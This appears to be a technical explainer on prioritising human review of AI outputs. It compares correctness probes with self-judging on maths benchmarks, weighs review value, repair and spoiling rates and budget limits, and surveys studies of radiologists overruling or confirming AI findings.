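### Two scores from one judgment

Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each attempted the test problems of GSM8K and of the harder MATH benchmark, then judged their own solutions. The three models and two benchmarks give six settings.

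The judge's score is the yes-probability introduced earlier. It comes from a prompt that asks whether the solution is correct, and it needs no labels. Companies that sell access to a model often reveal only the 20 most likely next tokens, but a score computed from those 20 has an AUROC within 0.0001 of the full version's.

The probe takes several steps to build and needs access to the model's internals.

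1. Run the same judging prompt again and stop at the point where the verdict is due. Record the output of every attention head there. (Attention heads are parallel components in each layer that gather information from earlier text.)
2. For each head $j$, use the training answers to find the weighted sum of its outputs that best separates right answers from wrong ones. The weights are $w_j=\Sigma_j^{-1}(\mu_j^{\text{right}}-\mu_j^{\text{wrong}})$, where the $\mu$ terms are the average outputs for each group and $\Sigma_j$ describes how the outputs vary within the groups.
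3. Keep the 32 heads whose weighted sums have the highest AUROC, and join their raw outputs into one list of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.
4. Train a small neural network to predict correctness from that list. Do this five times from different random starts and average the results.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favors the probes, because each probe was trained on about 7,000 labelled answers. A stricter test would compare the probes with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the judge's probability and other information available from outside the model.

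### Errors caught at a 5% budget

The probe found more errors than the judge did in all six settings. The table gives recall when a reviewer checks 5% of the answers, along with the highest recall possible at that budget.

| Setting | Wrong answers | Maximum recall | Judge | Probe | Probe's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 80 of 1,319 | 82.5% | 26.3% | 48.8% | 22.5 (12.5 to 30.0) |
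| Qwen, GSM8K | 107 of 1,319 | 61.7% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 9.3 (1.9 to 17.8) |
| Llama, GSM8K | 233 of 1,307 | 27.9% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 10.7 (6.4 to 14.2) |
| Gemma, MATH | 897 of 4,883 | 27.2% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 5.5 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Qwen, MATH | 1,334 of 4,949 | 18.5% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 1.3 (0.4 to 2.2) |
| Llama, MATH | 2,208 of 4,466 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 2.1 (1.5 to 2.6) |

The intervals above are converted from those Gulati and Wunder give for the residual error rate, using the identity that links that rate to recall. They account for variation in which test problems were sampled, but not for variation between training runs of the probe.

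The leads are much smaller on MATH, and much of the difference is due to the ceiling. For Llama on MATH, the probe reached the maximum. About 177 of the 223 answers reviewed under the judge's ranking were wrong and the other 46 were correct, so no score could have led this judge by more than 2.1 points.

Dividing recall by its maximum makes the settings easier to compare. When there are fewer reviews than errors, as in all six settings, the result is precision at budget. For Llama on MATH, it was about 100% with the probe and 79% with the judge. For Gemma on GSM8K, it was 59% and 32%. The probe's leads of 21 and 27 points are much closer together than its leads in recall, which were 2.1 and 22.5 points. Qwen on MATH has the smallest difference on both measures, with precision of 92% for the probe and 85% for the judge, because its judge was already good at picking out wrong answers.

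The "wrong" labels on MATH are slightly unreliable, though. The marking program compares formulas mostly as text, so it treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Some of the errors the probe caught may have been correct answers in an unexpected format, because a probe trained on the same labels could learn to spot such answers.

The researchers also excluded answers that hit the length limit before finishing. For Llama on MATH, this removed 534 of 5,000 answers, many of which would probably never have finished. A simple program can flag such answers, so a real review system wouldn't need a probe to find them.

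### When AUROC misses the difference

For Qwen on GSM8K, AUROC doesn't separate the probe from the judge, since the 95% interval for the probe's AUROC minus the judge's runs from −0.048 to +0.017. But at a 5% review budget, the probe found 43 errors and the judge found 33.

Average recall over all budgets, which AUROC determines, was 83.0% for the probe and 84.3% for the judge. Since the probe had much higher recall at the 5% budget, the judge must have had higher recall at some larger budgets. The probe also had higher average precision, at 0.538 compared with 0.419 for the judge. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each error's position in the queue, so it gives more weight to the front.

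The evidence from this one setting is fairly weak, because the lower end of the recall interval corresponds to a lead of only two errors, and testing six settings gives six chances for a misleading result. The consistent direction across all six is more convincing than any one interval near zero.

Some of the high AUROC of Qwen's judge may also come from familiarity with GSM8K, which is older than the model. When the researchers gave the models GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, the judge's AUROC fell from 0.873 to 0.783, a larger drop than for any other score. But the new problems came from only 100 templates, and the interval for the drop includes zero.

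### Larger budgets

At a 10% budget, the probe was still ahead in all six settings, but only four of the intervals excluded zero. At 20%, its lead on GSM8K had grown for Llama but nearly disappeared for Gemma and Qwen. On MATH, it stayed ahead at every budget that Gulati and Wunder report.

The number of reviews per error probably explains much of this pattern. A 20% budget on GSM8K allows 264 reviews, which is 3.3 for each of Gemma's errors and 2.5 for each of Qwen's, so the reviewer can still reach an error ranked behind many correct answers. In the other four settings, a 20% budget allows at most 1.1 reviews per error, so each correct answer ranked near the front is likely to push an error out of the budget.

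A team choosing between these scores should therefore estimate how many errors there will be before deciding whether to build a probe. For Gemma on GSM8K, the probe nearly doubles the number of errors caught if the team can check one answer in twenty. If it can check one in five, the judge does about as well and needs no labels.

### When the best method depends on the budget

The probe's lead faded in two of those settings, but the judge didn't clearly overtake it. The order changes more clearly in an experiment from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026). It uses HUMAINE, a dataset collected from 23,404 people in the US and UK for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). Participants chatted with two unnamed language models side by side on a topic of their choice. They then said which was better, or called a tie, on four criteria: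 task performance, communication style, fluidity of the interaction, and trust and safety. They also chose an overall winner.

Pan and colleagues predicted the overall winner from the four criteria. They coded each criterion as +1 for one model, −1 for the other or 0 for a tie, and picked the model favoured by the average. On the later of two data releases, this gave 26,710 verdicts. Overall, the participant had chosen the other model in 487 of these (1.8%) and called a tie in another 1,548.

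The researchers then asked which verdicts a person should check first. Five of their methods were as follows.

- **Narrow margin** starts with verdicts whose average is closest to zero.
- **Any conflict** starts with verdicts where at least one criterion favours the losing model, in random order.
- **Two against one** starts with verdicts where two criteria favour the winner, one favours the loser and one is tied, also in random order.
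- **Conflict, then margin** puts the conflicts first and sorts by margin within each group.
- **Learned risk** uses a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting probabilities, fitted to errors among 18,674 verdicts from the earlier release.

The table gives the share of the 487 opposite verdicts that each method would put in front of a reviewer.

| Review first | 1% | 5% | 8.3% | 10% | 20% |
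|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 3.2% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 32.1% | 64.1% |
| Any conflict | 5.4% | 26.8% | 44.6% | 53.6% | 63.8% |
| Two against one | 6.5% | 32.5% | 54.0% | 54.9% | 59.9% |
| Conflict, then margin | 6.5% | 32.5% | 54.0% | 57.4% | 74.2% |
| Learned risk | 13.1% | 42.9% | 53.8% | 59.8% | 76.3% |

Which ranking method finds more errors depends on the review budget. At a budget of 8.3%, "two against one" finds twice as many errors as "narrow margin", a lead of 27.3 points (95% interval 23.0 to 30.7). At 20%, "narrow margin" leads by 4 points.

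The two-against-one group contains 2,222 verdicts, exactly filling the 8.3% budget, and 263 of them are errors. Once reviewers have checked this group, the method cannot rank the remaining 24,488 verdicts, of which fewer than 1% are errors, so it picks from them at random. With narrow margin, by contrast, more than 5,000 verdicts tie for the smallest margin, so reviewers find errors at a steady but modest rate up to a 20% budget.

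Learned risk finds twice as many errors as the two-against-one method at a 1% budget and about the same number at 8.3%. At small budgets, it seems to choose from the same group but take the riskiest patterns first. This advantage disappears once reviewers can check the whole group, because the order no longer matters. At 20%, learned risk finds more errors again because it can also rank the answers outside the group. Testing the two methods only at 8.3% would wrongly suggest that the labels don't help.

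The comparison also depends on what counts as an error. If a verdict also counts as wrong whenever the participant called a tie, there are 2,035 errors. With a review budget of 8.3%, learned risk (refitted to this definition) finds 32.5% of them and two against one finds 23.7%, although the two methods were nearly equal under the narrower definition. With a budget of 20%, learned risk finds 61.3%, narrow margin 55.7% and two against one 33.5%.

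The intervals may be too narrow, because some participants took part more than once and the data don't identify them. The scores also come from human ratings on four criteria, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well a language model's own score would do. But rankings that sort answers into a few large groups can easily cross in this way.

### What a probe picks up

A probe could do well by detecting surface features common in wrong solutions. Gulati and Wunder tested this with a classifier that uses only seven such features: the numbers of characters, words, lines, digits and arithmetic symbols, whether the solution contains an answer marker, and the size of the final number. Its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.80. For Llama, it ranked answers better than the judge did on both datasets.

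The probe outperformed this classifier in every setting. Removing whatever a linear formula could predict from the seven features lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.012 to 0.035. The probe therefore uses information beyond these features, which could still include other aspects of style.

It is also unclear whether such a probe detects errors or the model's own judgement that an answer is wrong. The two usually agree, so we can't tell from correctness labels alone which one the probe detects. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases where they disagree: correct answers that the model labels wrong when asked, and wrong answers that it labels correct. The study covered four models and questions about maths and film actors. The simplest probe projected each answer's activations onto the difference between the average activations for correct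 and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements.

Lu trained this probe on one subject and tested it on the other. In each of eight tests, the probe scored wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers the model rejected in 57% to 87% of pairs. Lu also separated the part of the activations associated with correctness from the part associated with the model's endorsement. Even within a single subject, the correctness part ranked these conflicting cases better than chance in only one of eight tests.

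If the probe in a review system works the same way, confident errors will stay at the back of the queue. However, Lu deliberately selected cases of strong disagreement and used linear probes, whereas Gulati and Wunder's probe is nonlinear. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, gives a more hopeful result. With a budget to review 20% of answers, its probes caught 26% to 40% of confident errors, while methods based on the model's output caught 7% to 25%. Random picking would catch 20%, so some output-based methods did worse than no ranking on these errors. The probes still missed most confident errors. On one of the study's datasets, which had only 70 to 146 errors, the probe's lead over the model's stated probability of being right was between 0 and 7 points, with intervals of about 12 points either way.

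### Moving the probe to another dataset

Training a probe once and reusing it would reduce the need for expensive labels. Gulati and Wunder tried this by training on GSM8K and testing on MATH, and vice versa. The table compares the AUROCs.

| Model | Tested on | Judge | Probe trained on the same dataset | Probe trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
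| Gemma | MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Qwen | MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Llama | MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

The probe lost between 0.040 and 0.270, and every interval excludes zero. In five of the six cases, the transferred probe was worse than the judge, which needs no training. The loss in recall at a 5% budget could be larger or smaller.

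The change of dataset may not be the only cause. For GSM8K, the researchers ran the models with 16-bit weights and let them write up to 2,048 tokens per answer. For MATH, they used 8-bit weights, which are less precise, and allowed 4,096 tokens. The lower precision alone could alter the activations that the probe reads. Separating the causes would require changing the dataset, the precision and the token limit one at a time.

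Removing the surface features made transfer to MATH much worse. Llama's AUROC fell to 0.448, slightly worse than random ranking. The correction subtracts the part of the activations that the surface features predict. If that relationship is different on MATH, a correction learned on GSM8K subtracts the wrong amount, which adds error. The classifier that used only the seven surface features lost at most 0.030 AUROC in any transfer direction, but it clearly beat the judge only for Llama on MATH.

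Results differ across other studies on how well probes transfer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), probes trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of commonsense questions, while probes trained on those questions reached 0.63 to 0.69. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on GSM8K did nearly as well on the much harder OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench. Performance dropped slightly more in the other direction, but the probe still beat every baseline. Both of those datasets are mathematical, like GSM8K and MATH, so a probe can still work when the maths benchmark changes.

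*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) uses the same small Gemma model throughout, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the data. Its probes predict errors before the model starts to answer. Using 250 of the model's 2,560 internal features instead of all of them raised the AUROC on held-out medical questions from 0.627 to 0.689. Larger probes may do worse partly because they can learn more quirks of their training data.

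Until someone separates the causes, a team that changes its model, data or generation settings needs to check the probe against labels from the new setup. If it has no such labels, the judge is the safer choice, based on Gulati and Wunder's evidence.

### Sending questions to a vote

A ranking can also decide which questions get more computation. Gulati and Wunder sent the 10% of GSM8K questions with the lowest scores to the five-sample majority vote described earlier. This requires an average of 1.5 solutions per question, compared with 6 when every question goes to a vote.

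Of the two models tested, Llama gained much more from voting than Gemma. On the full set of questions, voting corrected 120 of Llama's wrong answers and made 28 correct ones wrong. For Gemma, it corrected 19 and made 7 wrong. The table shows the net gain in correct answers from voting on a tenth of the questions, calculated from the reported changes in accuracy.

| Questions chosen by | Llama, 1,308 questions | Gemma, 1,319 questions |
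|---|---|---|
| Random picking | 9 | 1 |
| Seven surface features | 25 | 9 |
| Judge | 22 | 13 |
| Probe | 38 | 13 |
| Oracle | 120 | 19 |

The probe beat random picking by 2.20 points of accuracy for Llama (95% interval 1.18 to 3.04) and by 0.89 for Gemma (0.34 to 1.53). For Llama, it also beat the judge, by 1.22 points (0.23 to 2.14) at a 10% budget and by 2.06 at 20%. For Gemma, the probe and the judge did equally well at 10%. Llama's judge was weaker than Gemma's, so the probe had more room to improve on it. For both models, simple counts of features such as words and digits produced more than half of the probe's gain over random picking. The results come from one set of five samples per question, so a new set could change them.

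For Llama, the oracle reaches 91.7% accuracy by sending only the 9.2% of questions where the vote corrects a wrong answer. Voting on every question reaches 89.5%, because it also changes 28 correct answers to wrong ones.

At the 10% budget, the probe achieved 66% of the oracle's gain over random picking for Gemma but only 26% for Llama. The budget explains part of this difference. Gemma got 77 questions wrong, which would all fit within the 131 that go to a vote. Llama got 229 wrong, but only 130 go to a vote. Even if a score perfectly distinguished wrong answers from right ones, the 130 would be a random selection of Llama's errors, and the vote would repair about 68 of them on average. Repairing closer to 120 would require a score that predicted which wrong answers the vote can fix.

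## Choosing the reviews that change the outcome

Human reviewers can't fix every wrong answer they review. Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two AI-written answers about a company's accounts. The first has a 90% chance of being wrong, but its error would be a vague overstatement, which the reviewer could correct only 20% of the time. The second has a 50% chance of being wrong, and its error would be a misquoted figure, which the reviewer could correct from the cited table 90% of the time. Reviewing the first answer corrects 0.18 errors on average and reviewing the second corrects 0.45, so the second is the better one to review even though it is less likely to be wrong.

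The importance of the error and the time needed to check it also matter. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine these factors into one number. If $e$ is the probability that an answer is wrong, $r$ the probability that review fixes it if so, $v$ the benefit of the fix and $k$ the cost of the review, then

$$\text{review value}=\frac{e\,r\,v}{k}.$$

Sorting by $e$ alone is sure to give the same order as the product only if the other factors are equal or rank the answers the same way. Sorting by the product also requires calibrated error probabilities, whereas a reviewer who takes the 100 lowest scores needs only the right order. Suppose two answers have error probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and repair probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The products are 0.45 and 0.48, so the second answer comes first. Squaring the error probabilities would leave their order unchanged,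 but the products would become 0.41 and 0.29, and the first answer would wrongly move ahead.

If every review takes the same time and the benefits add up, sorting by review value selects the best possible set. When review times differ, sorting by value per minute is only an approximation, because half a review is usually worth nothing. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes. One review takes 40 minutes and prevents an expected loss of $100, and two others take 30 minutes each and prevent $70 each. Sorting picks the first review, which leaves too little time for either of the others, though together they would prevent $140. Finding the best set is the knapsack problem, a standard problem in computer science. The loss from sorting is always less than the benefit of the first review that doesn't fit, so it hardly matters when the budget covers hundreds of small reviews.

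### A test with constructed errors

Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers based on two public datasets, one of financial tables and text and one of scientific claims. To make half of the answers wrong, the researchers changed a number, reversed a direction, added an unsupported claim, overstated the scope of a finding or gave the wrong conclusion. One queue ranked answers by their estimated risk of being wrong. The other multiplied that risk by the repairability and impact of the type of error each answer seemed to contain. Every review cost the same.

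The first of the two main measures is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews, which is 1 minus recall. The second is the share of wrong answers that remain uncorrected. A reviewed error counts as corrected only if a fixed rule can repair it from the public evidence. The table gives averages over 32 runs.

| Budget | Unreviewed, risk queue | Unreviewed, value queue | Uncorrected, random | Uncorrected, risk queue | Uncorrected, value queue | Uncorrected, oracle |
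|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 95.6% | 96.2% | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| 20% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 91.1% | 88.1% | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| 40% | 27.4% | 21.9% | 82.3% | 70.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

At the two smallest budgets, reviewing answers in the risk queue's order led to fewer corrections than random picking, even though it turned up twice as many errors. Most of the errors ranked first were of kinds that the rule couldn't repair. At the 20% budget, nearly all of the 144 reviews in each queue went to wrong answers, but the risk queue led to about 43 corrections and the value queue to about 102.

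An ablation shows that this gain doesn't depend on detecting errors better. The researchers built three review queues using the same risk scores from a stronger verifier. At a 20% budget, all 144 reviews in each queue went to wrong answers. Ranking by risk alone led to 84 corrections, and multiplying risk by repairability raised this to 144. Multiplying by impact as well lowered it to 120, because the error types with the highest impact were harder to repair.

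The experiment is a fair demonstration of the mechanism, but its numbers are weak evidence of how a real queue would perform. The researchers constructed the errors and set the repairabilities by hand. They gave changed numbers a repairability of 1 and overstated scope 0.09, and their repair rule could fix every changed number and no overstated scope. The ranking therefore used values that closely reflected the rule later used to grade it. When they raised both components of every repairability by 0.2, which blurs the differences between types, the value queue's advantage at a 20% budget disappeared. Rewording the answers to remove telltale phrases cut the original advantage from 16.5 points to 7.7.

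The rule also assigns no value to withholding a wrong answer that nobody can fix. At a 20% review budget, the value queue left every overstated scope unreviewed. It left 67% of impact-weighted wrongness unreviewed, compared with 55% for the risk queue. By this measure, a reviewer who could block bad answers without fixing them would have done more good with the risk queue.

Repairability varies a lot in practice, and teams can measure it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of an AI system's false alarms caused by benign macrocalcifications (larger calcium deposits), 46% of those caused by benign microcalcifications and only 21% of those caused by benign masses. How often a reviewer notices errors is not a safe substitute for how often it corrects them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected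 81.5% of its own errors but corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%.

### Reviews that would change the decision

A reviewer can also add information to the model's estimate without changing the decision. Suppose a correct decision to treat a patient is worth 5 points, a correct decision not to treat is worth 1, and mistakes are worth 0. Treating is better whenever the probability of disease is above 1/6.

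Suppose the model gives one patient a 60% probability of disease, and a radiologist's opinion would move it to either 25% or 90%. The doctor would treat in both cases, so the opinion has no effect. For another patient, the model gives 20%, and the opinion would move it to 5% or 50%. The doctor would treat at 20% or 50%, but not at 5%, where treating is worth 0.25 points on average and not treating is worth 0.95. Switching therefore gains 0.70 points. The opinion has a two-thirds chance of lowering the probability to 5%, because the two possibilities must average 20%, so asking the radiologist is worth about 0.47 points.

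Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, call this quantity boundary regret:

$$\text{boundary regret}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a R_a(p')-R_{a_0}(p')\Big],$$

where $p'$ is the probability after the human opinion, $R_a(p')$ is the expected reward of action $a$, and $a_0$ is the action that the model's probability alone would favor. They prove that it equals the expected value of consulting the human, if all the probabilities are right.

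They then used an estimate of it to decide which chest X-rays a radiologist should read. Five radiologists and five conditions gave 25 reader-task pairs, each with about 350 X-rays for the comparison. The majority opinion of the other four radiologists served as the truth. The rival methods were these:

- Margin picks the X-rays whose probability is closest to the decision threshold.
- Entropy picks those on which the model is most uncertain.
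- Residual expertise picks those where the radiologist should improve the prediction most.
- Learning to defer trains a classifier to recognize cases where the radiologist's input leads to a better decision.

The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, when all correct decisions have the same value.

| Budget | Boundary regret | Margin or entropy | Residual expertise | Learning to defer (logistic) | Learning to defer (tree) | Random |
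|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 16.4 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 32.5 | 20.2 |

Margin and entropy choose the same X-rays here because the threshold is 50%, where the model is most uncertain. Boundary regret beat margin in 20 of the 25 pairs at a 5% budget and in all 25 at 50%. Its large lead over learning to defer comes mostly from the choice of a logistic classifier, since a small decision tree closed 80% to 91% of the gap. In a wider check with six image classifiers and eight radiologists, boundary regret led margin by 0.9 points at a 20% budget and by almost nothing at 5%.

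Most review systems could not achieve gains nearly this large. Randomly chosen reviews added about 0.4 correct decisions each, so the classifier must have been wrong on roughly 40% of the X-rays or more.

The advantage also depended on the rewards. With the 5-to-1 rewards from the example above, boundary regret and margin tied in 22 of the 25 pairs at budgets of 5% and 10%, and margin was slightly ahead on average at 50%. With the rewards reversed, the threshold rose to 5/6, where the model had few borderline cases, and no method gained much. Margin is sensible to try first because it needs no data about the reviewers.

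It matters more to decide how serious each kind of mistake is before ranking anything. Shah and colleagues ranked the X-rays as if all correct decisions were equally valuable, then scored the results with the 5-to-1 rewards. At budgets up to 20%, this ranking selected none of the X-rays that the ranking built for the 5-to-1 rewards selected. At 20%, its average reward was 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the other ranking.

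### When reviewers spoil correct answers

Boundary regret is never negative, because it assumes that someone weighs the human opinion correctly and ignores it when it is too weak. But in most review systems the reviewer's answer replaces the AI's, so reviewers can turn correct answers into wrong ones, as majority voting did with some of Llama's maths answers.

Suppose a reviewer fixes a wrong answer with probability $r$ and spoils a correct one with probability $h$. Reviewing an answer that is wrong with probability $e$ changes the expected number of correct answers by $er-(1-e)h$. This is positive when

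$$e>\frac{h}{r+h}.$$

With $r=0.8$ and $h=0.05$, the threshold is 5.9%. If 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the average answer is only just worth reviewing. Reviewing all 1,000 fixes 48 wrong answers and spoils 47 correct ones, which raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

A ranking that puts 70% of the errors in the first fifth of the queue does far better. Reviewing those 200 answers fixes about 34 of the 42 errors and makes about 8 of the 158 correct answers wrong, which raises accuracy by 2.6 points. Reviewing the other 800 as well would fix about 14 more errors but make about 39 more correct answers wrong, undoing nearly all of the gain.

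The best budget is therefore between nothing and everything, at the point where the next answer's probability of being wrong falls to $h/(r+h)$. The table shows the net number of answers improved with ranking A from the earlier examples, which puts 36 of the 60 errors in the first 100 reviews. In every column, the reviewer fixes 80% of the errors they review.

| Answers reviewed | Spoils none | Spoils 2% | Spoils 5% | Spoils 10% |
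|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| 100 | 28.8 | 27.5 | 25.6 | 22.4 |
| 200 | 36.0 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 20.5 |
| 500 | 43.2 | 34.3 | 20.9 | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 48.0 | 29.2 | 1.0 | −46.0 |

If time is free, a careful reviewer should check everything, but one who spoils a tenth of the correct answers should stop after about 100. Unlike overoptimization at large $n$, this damage comes from the reviewer and can occur even when the score is sound. If reviewing time is paid, the best budget is smaller still. When a review costs as much as $k$ correct answers are worth, the threshold rises to $(h+k)/(r+h)$. If spoiling an answer is worse than leaving one wrong, $h$ also needs a larger weight.

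Corrections to answers early in the queue deserve more trust than corrections to later ones. In the example where the first 200 answers contain 70% of the errors, about 81% of the changes that affect correctness in that group are improvements, compared with about 27% among the other 800. A system could therefore require a second reviewer to agree before it changes an answer that scored well.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same break-even condition for adding another model call. The repair rate has to be 3 times the spoiling rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. In one test, Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again after seeing solutions by Mistral, another open model. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263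 answers and spoiled 10.

A team can't tell how often review fixes wrong answers or spoils right ones just by comparing accuracy before and after. In Reitich's example, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 maths problems right, but only 183 after a round of self-correction. Self-correction could have fixed none of the 9 errors and spoiled 8 right answers, or fixed all 9 and spoiled 17. To find both rates, the team has to record whether each answer was correct before and after review.

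### How often people overrule a correct AI

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured a best budget of this kind at Google DeepMind. An AI fact-checker and paid online raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the raters 80.6%. Replacing the AI's verdicts with the raters' on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a budget of 15%, raised accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%. Replacing all of them, a budget of 100%, would have lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

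The individual raters' results on similar sentences are consistent with the threshold. In a later round, they correctly judged 61.5% of the low-confidence sentences that the AI had got wrong and misjudged 28.7% of those it had got right. At these rates, review improves accuracy when the AI's probability of error is above about 32%. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of those 280 sentences, compared with 12.3% of the full set. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff on the same data, so the 1.6 points may be slightly too high, but more practised raters later reached 90.3% with the same cutoff.

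But low confidence doesn't guarantee that people will do better than the AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave lay raters a mix of difficult science questions, long documents, fact-checking and deception detection. The 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident were also hard for the raters, who got 28.4% right compared with the model's 37.7%. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of all questions, and the best way of dividing the work raised accuracy by just 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Judging by the overall figures, the raters would have corrected about 29% of the AI's errors and replaced about 40% of its correct answers with wrong ones, so review would have improved accuracy only where the AI's probability of error was above nearly 60%. Experts might well have done better.

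Medical experts overrule correct AI results too. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system with radiologists who could choose to consult it. The radiologists reported all 37 fractures that the AI missed, but missed 57 of the roughly 530 that it found. Because they also raised fewer false alarms, the totals were close, with 1,067 correct results for the radiologists and 1,075 for the AI alone. In some of the 57 cases, the radiologist may never have looked at the AI's output.

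In breast screening, the value of overruling depends on how one weighs false alarms against missed cancers. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used records from 45,602 women to test a system in which an AI replaced the second human reader and pairs of readers settled disputed cases. Arbitration raised specificity, the share of healthy women who avoid a recall, from 88.2% to 96.8%, but lowered sensitivity, the share of cancers that lead to a recall, from 65.4% to 49.2%. It prevented about 3,900 false alarms and missed 117 more cancers, or about 33 false alarms avoided for each additional cancer missed.

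The readers overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Most of these cancers were found only after the original screening, through symptoms or at the next round. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so readers who looked there had good reason to disagree.

How often people are right to overrule the AI varies just as widely. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation 104 times and reached the right diagnosis in 33 of them. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 situations and were right in 76. That majority was at least five radiologists, whose agreement should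 be much more reliable than one person's opinion. Experience also helps. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents.

### The effect of workload

The calculations so far assume that $r$ and $h$ stay the same however many answers a person reviews. Tired or hurried reviewers probably miss more errors. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that radiologists who double their reading rate increase their risk of overlooking something by 25%. In the example above, the same increase would raise the share of missed errors from 20% to 25% and lower $r$ to 0.75. Reviewing all 1,000 answers at that speed would fix 45 and spoil 47, so the tiny gain from full review would become a loss.

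Long shifts also affect error rates, although the measured effects are sometimes small. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, radiologists' errors peak between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. For X-rays, ultrasound and CT, the rate of major discrepancies was 0.13% in daytime shifts and 0.14% overnight. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, it was 0.15% in daytime shifts and 0.23% overnight.

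Repeated warnings can also lose their effect. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a finding that clinicians' acceptance of alerts falls by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit.

A good ranking makes errors rarer towards the back of the queue, which may also make them easier to miss. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limits of human supervision, points to evidence that inspectors miss a larger share of their targets when those targets are rare. If so, $r$ falls where $e$ is already low, and the best budget is smaller than it would be if the rates were constant. A team can check this by measuring its reviewers' repair and spoiling rates separately for the front and back of the queue, and for the beginning and end of a shift.

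## Filtering candidates when correct results are rare

When a model attempts open research problems, most of its answers are wrong, and reviewers look for the few that are right instead of the few errors they looked for in the queues described so far. A verifier can discard candidates before anyone reads them, but discarding a valid one may lose a discovery, and every invalid one it keeps takes up an expert's time.

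In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) limit the share of valid candidates that the verifier may reject and, within that limit, try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. Accuracy would be a poor goal, because if 2% of candidates are valid, a verifier that rejects everything is 98% accurate.

### Reviews per valid result

Suppose a share $p$ of $N$ candidates are valid. The verifier loses a share FNR of the valid ones (the false negative rate) and rejects a share TNR of the invalid ones (the true negative rate). Experts then review $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ valid candidates and $(1-p)N(1-\text{TNR})$ invalid ones. Dividing the total by the number of valid ones gives

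$$\text{reviews per valid result}=1+\frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p(1-\text{FNR})}.$$

Without a filter, finding one valid candidate takes $1/p$ reviews on average, or 50 when 2% of candidates are valid. A filter that rejects candidates at random removes the same share of valid and invalid ones, so the average stays at 50. The table shows how better filters perform on 1,000 candidates, 20 of them valid, if each filter rejects one of the valid candidates (5%).

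| Invalid candidates rejected | Invalid candidates left | Total reviews | Reviews per valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.4% | 604 | 623 | 32.8 |
| 70.4% | 290 | 309 | 16.3 |
| 90% | 98 | 117 | 6.2 |
| 99% | 10 | 29 | 1.5 |

While invalid candidates still dominate the queue, halving the share that gets through roughly halves the work.

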